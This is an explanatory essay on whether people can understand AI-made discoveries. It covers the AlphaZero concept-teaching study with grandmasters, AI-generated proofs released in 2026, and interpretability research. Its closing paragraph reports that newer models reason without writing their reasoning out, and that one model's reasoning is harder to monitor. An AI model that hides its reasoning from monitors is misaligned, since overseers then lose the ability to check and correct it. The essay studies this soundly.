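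*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines an AI producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles found his. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover modularity, the body of ideas behind Wiles's proof, which now organizes much of number theory. In September 2026, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, similarly called solving problems "only a proxy goal" for understanding, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

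The four-colour theorem may have no better explanation than that every case works out, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it has one humans can't grasp. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes Ian Stewart, who thinks it naive to expect every provable theorem to have an "intellectually satisfying proof". If this one doesn't, a superintelligence could check the cases faster than we can, but it couldn't give us a deeper reason why the theorem is true.

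### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a better place to look for knowledge that AI has and people lack, because programs have been far stronger than people for years. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to four grandmasters. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

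AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play. Each position it considers produces thousands of numbers inside its neural network. Schut and colleagues compared positions on the line AlphaZero chose with positions on lines it rejected, and looked for a set of weights v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ lists the numbers for a position on the chosen line, z⁻ lists those for a position on a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The researchers kept the weights as small as possible, so that most were zero, and called each set of weights a concept. The weighted sum scores a position on whatever AlphaZero seemed to be aiming at, such as more space for its pieces.

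Researchers looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that were both teachable and new to humans. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They discarded the 97.6% of concepts that failed this test. To check that the remaining concepts were new, they tested whether each one fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, and dropped the 27.1% that did not. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both tests.

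The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages without saying which player got which, and these correspond to the following scores:

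| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, provoked a pawn into advancing, and then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later, which justified the seemingly pointless loss of time. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the final square, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

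The lesson on another concept, valuing space over material, didn't work. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that rules of thumb make the concept harder to learn, because people learn early to bring the king to safety and not to give up pieces, while AlphaZero never learned such rules.

The overall gain is encouraging but uncertain. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The players may also have matched AlphaZero's moves more often partly because they had learned its style.

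Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". Their experiment supports this for the concepts they taught, but they had first discarded nearly all the others, mostly because another program couldn't learn them from examples. The experiment was therefore unlikely to reveal a concept that people can't learn. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, so the result doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the concepts.

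### Reading the proofs of autumn 2026

A model that can write has an advantage over AlphaZero as a teacher, but its writing isn't always much help. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is too hard to efficiently find approximations even slightly better than those current methods provide. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years but found the paper impossible to read without AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and scattered related claims across many pages. The central construction was new to her, and she called it "some alien craziness". When she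 asked OpenAI's Astra for a clear statement of what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled one from passages throughout the paper.

Her difficulties came partly from bad writing, which is much easier to fix than a gap between minds. Later that autumn, *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, on Aaronson's blog, included the abstract of a talk about what appears to be the same proof. The speaker offered specialists a "mental map" of it, named its main innovation and identified some ingredients that were interesting in themselves. Within weeks, at least one person apparently understood the "alien" construction well enough to teach it.

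People can also begin to understand a proof before anyone has read it in full. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The next day, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) outlined what the two proofs had in common. Both compress something and finish with diagonalization, the method Turing used when he imagined a program that does the opposite of what a tester predicts. Aaronson couldn't yet explain how the proofs avoid one of the obstacles that had defeated earlier attempts.

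Also on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as the cheapest cables that join a group of towns. Theorists had tried for decades to find a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. A method that used random choices already achieved this running time. The best one without them took longer by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network people could build, so removing it hardly matters in practice.

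Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. Simplifying an argument shows understanding better than verifying it does, because a reader can check each step without knowing its purpose but has to know which steps matter before removing any. The people who found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had shown the same ability a month earlier.

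The spanning-tree paper and the chess experiment suggest that experts can learn at least some of what AI discovers. But both examples are selected, because Schut and colleagues kept the teachable concepts and mathematicians write up the AI proofs they have managed to follow. A better test would be to take all 372 results from October and record each year how many people can explain without AI. If there were a few that nobody could explain after decades of effort, they would be the first places to look for an explanation humans cannot understand, though they might just be badly written or have no simple explanation.

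### Understanding the AI itself

Someone can understand the spanning-tree algorithm without knowing how Astra found it, just as physics students understand Newton's law without knowing what happened in Newton's brain. Conversely, Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves, but they weren't strong enough players to see why many of those moves were good.

Even the people who build modern AI don't know in detail how it works. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow compares neural networks with an older problem, Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can work out from a program's code what it computes. That rarely troubled programmers, because they had designed their programs and knew how they were supposed to work. Nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network this way, so Fortnow thinks that, for the most part, people can only study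 its inputs and outputs.

Interpretability researchers try to understand AI models by studying what happens inside them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of its models. The team hoped to break a network down into parts that people could understand and describe how they work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team has moved towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

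Neither team has shown that a full account is impossible, and some researchers have become more hopeful. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, the simple units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers once thought that networks packed unrelated ideas into the same neuron. In one early image model, for example, one neuron reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on the design of early networks. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the design.

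Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron does is not enough to understand a model, because its behaviour depends on how enormous numbers of neurons act together. A full description of those interactions might be as hard to take in as the 250,000-page proof.

People can also think they understand a model when they don't. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the pictures, because it tested so many points that some appeared active by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 points would give about 100 such errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing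 each explanation against clear alternatives.

A model's written reasoning is easier to follow, but it may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools to monitor its models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
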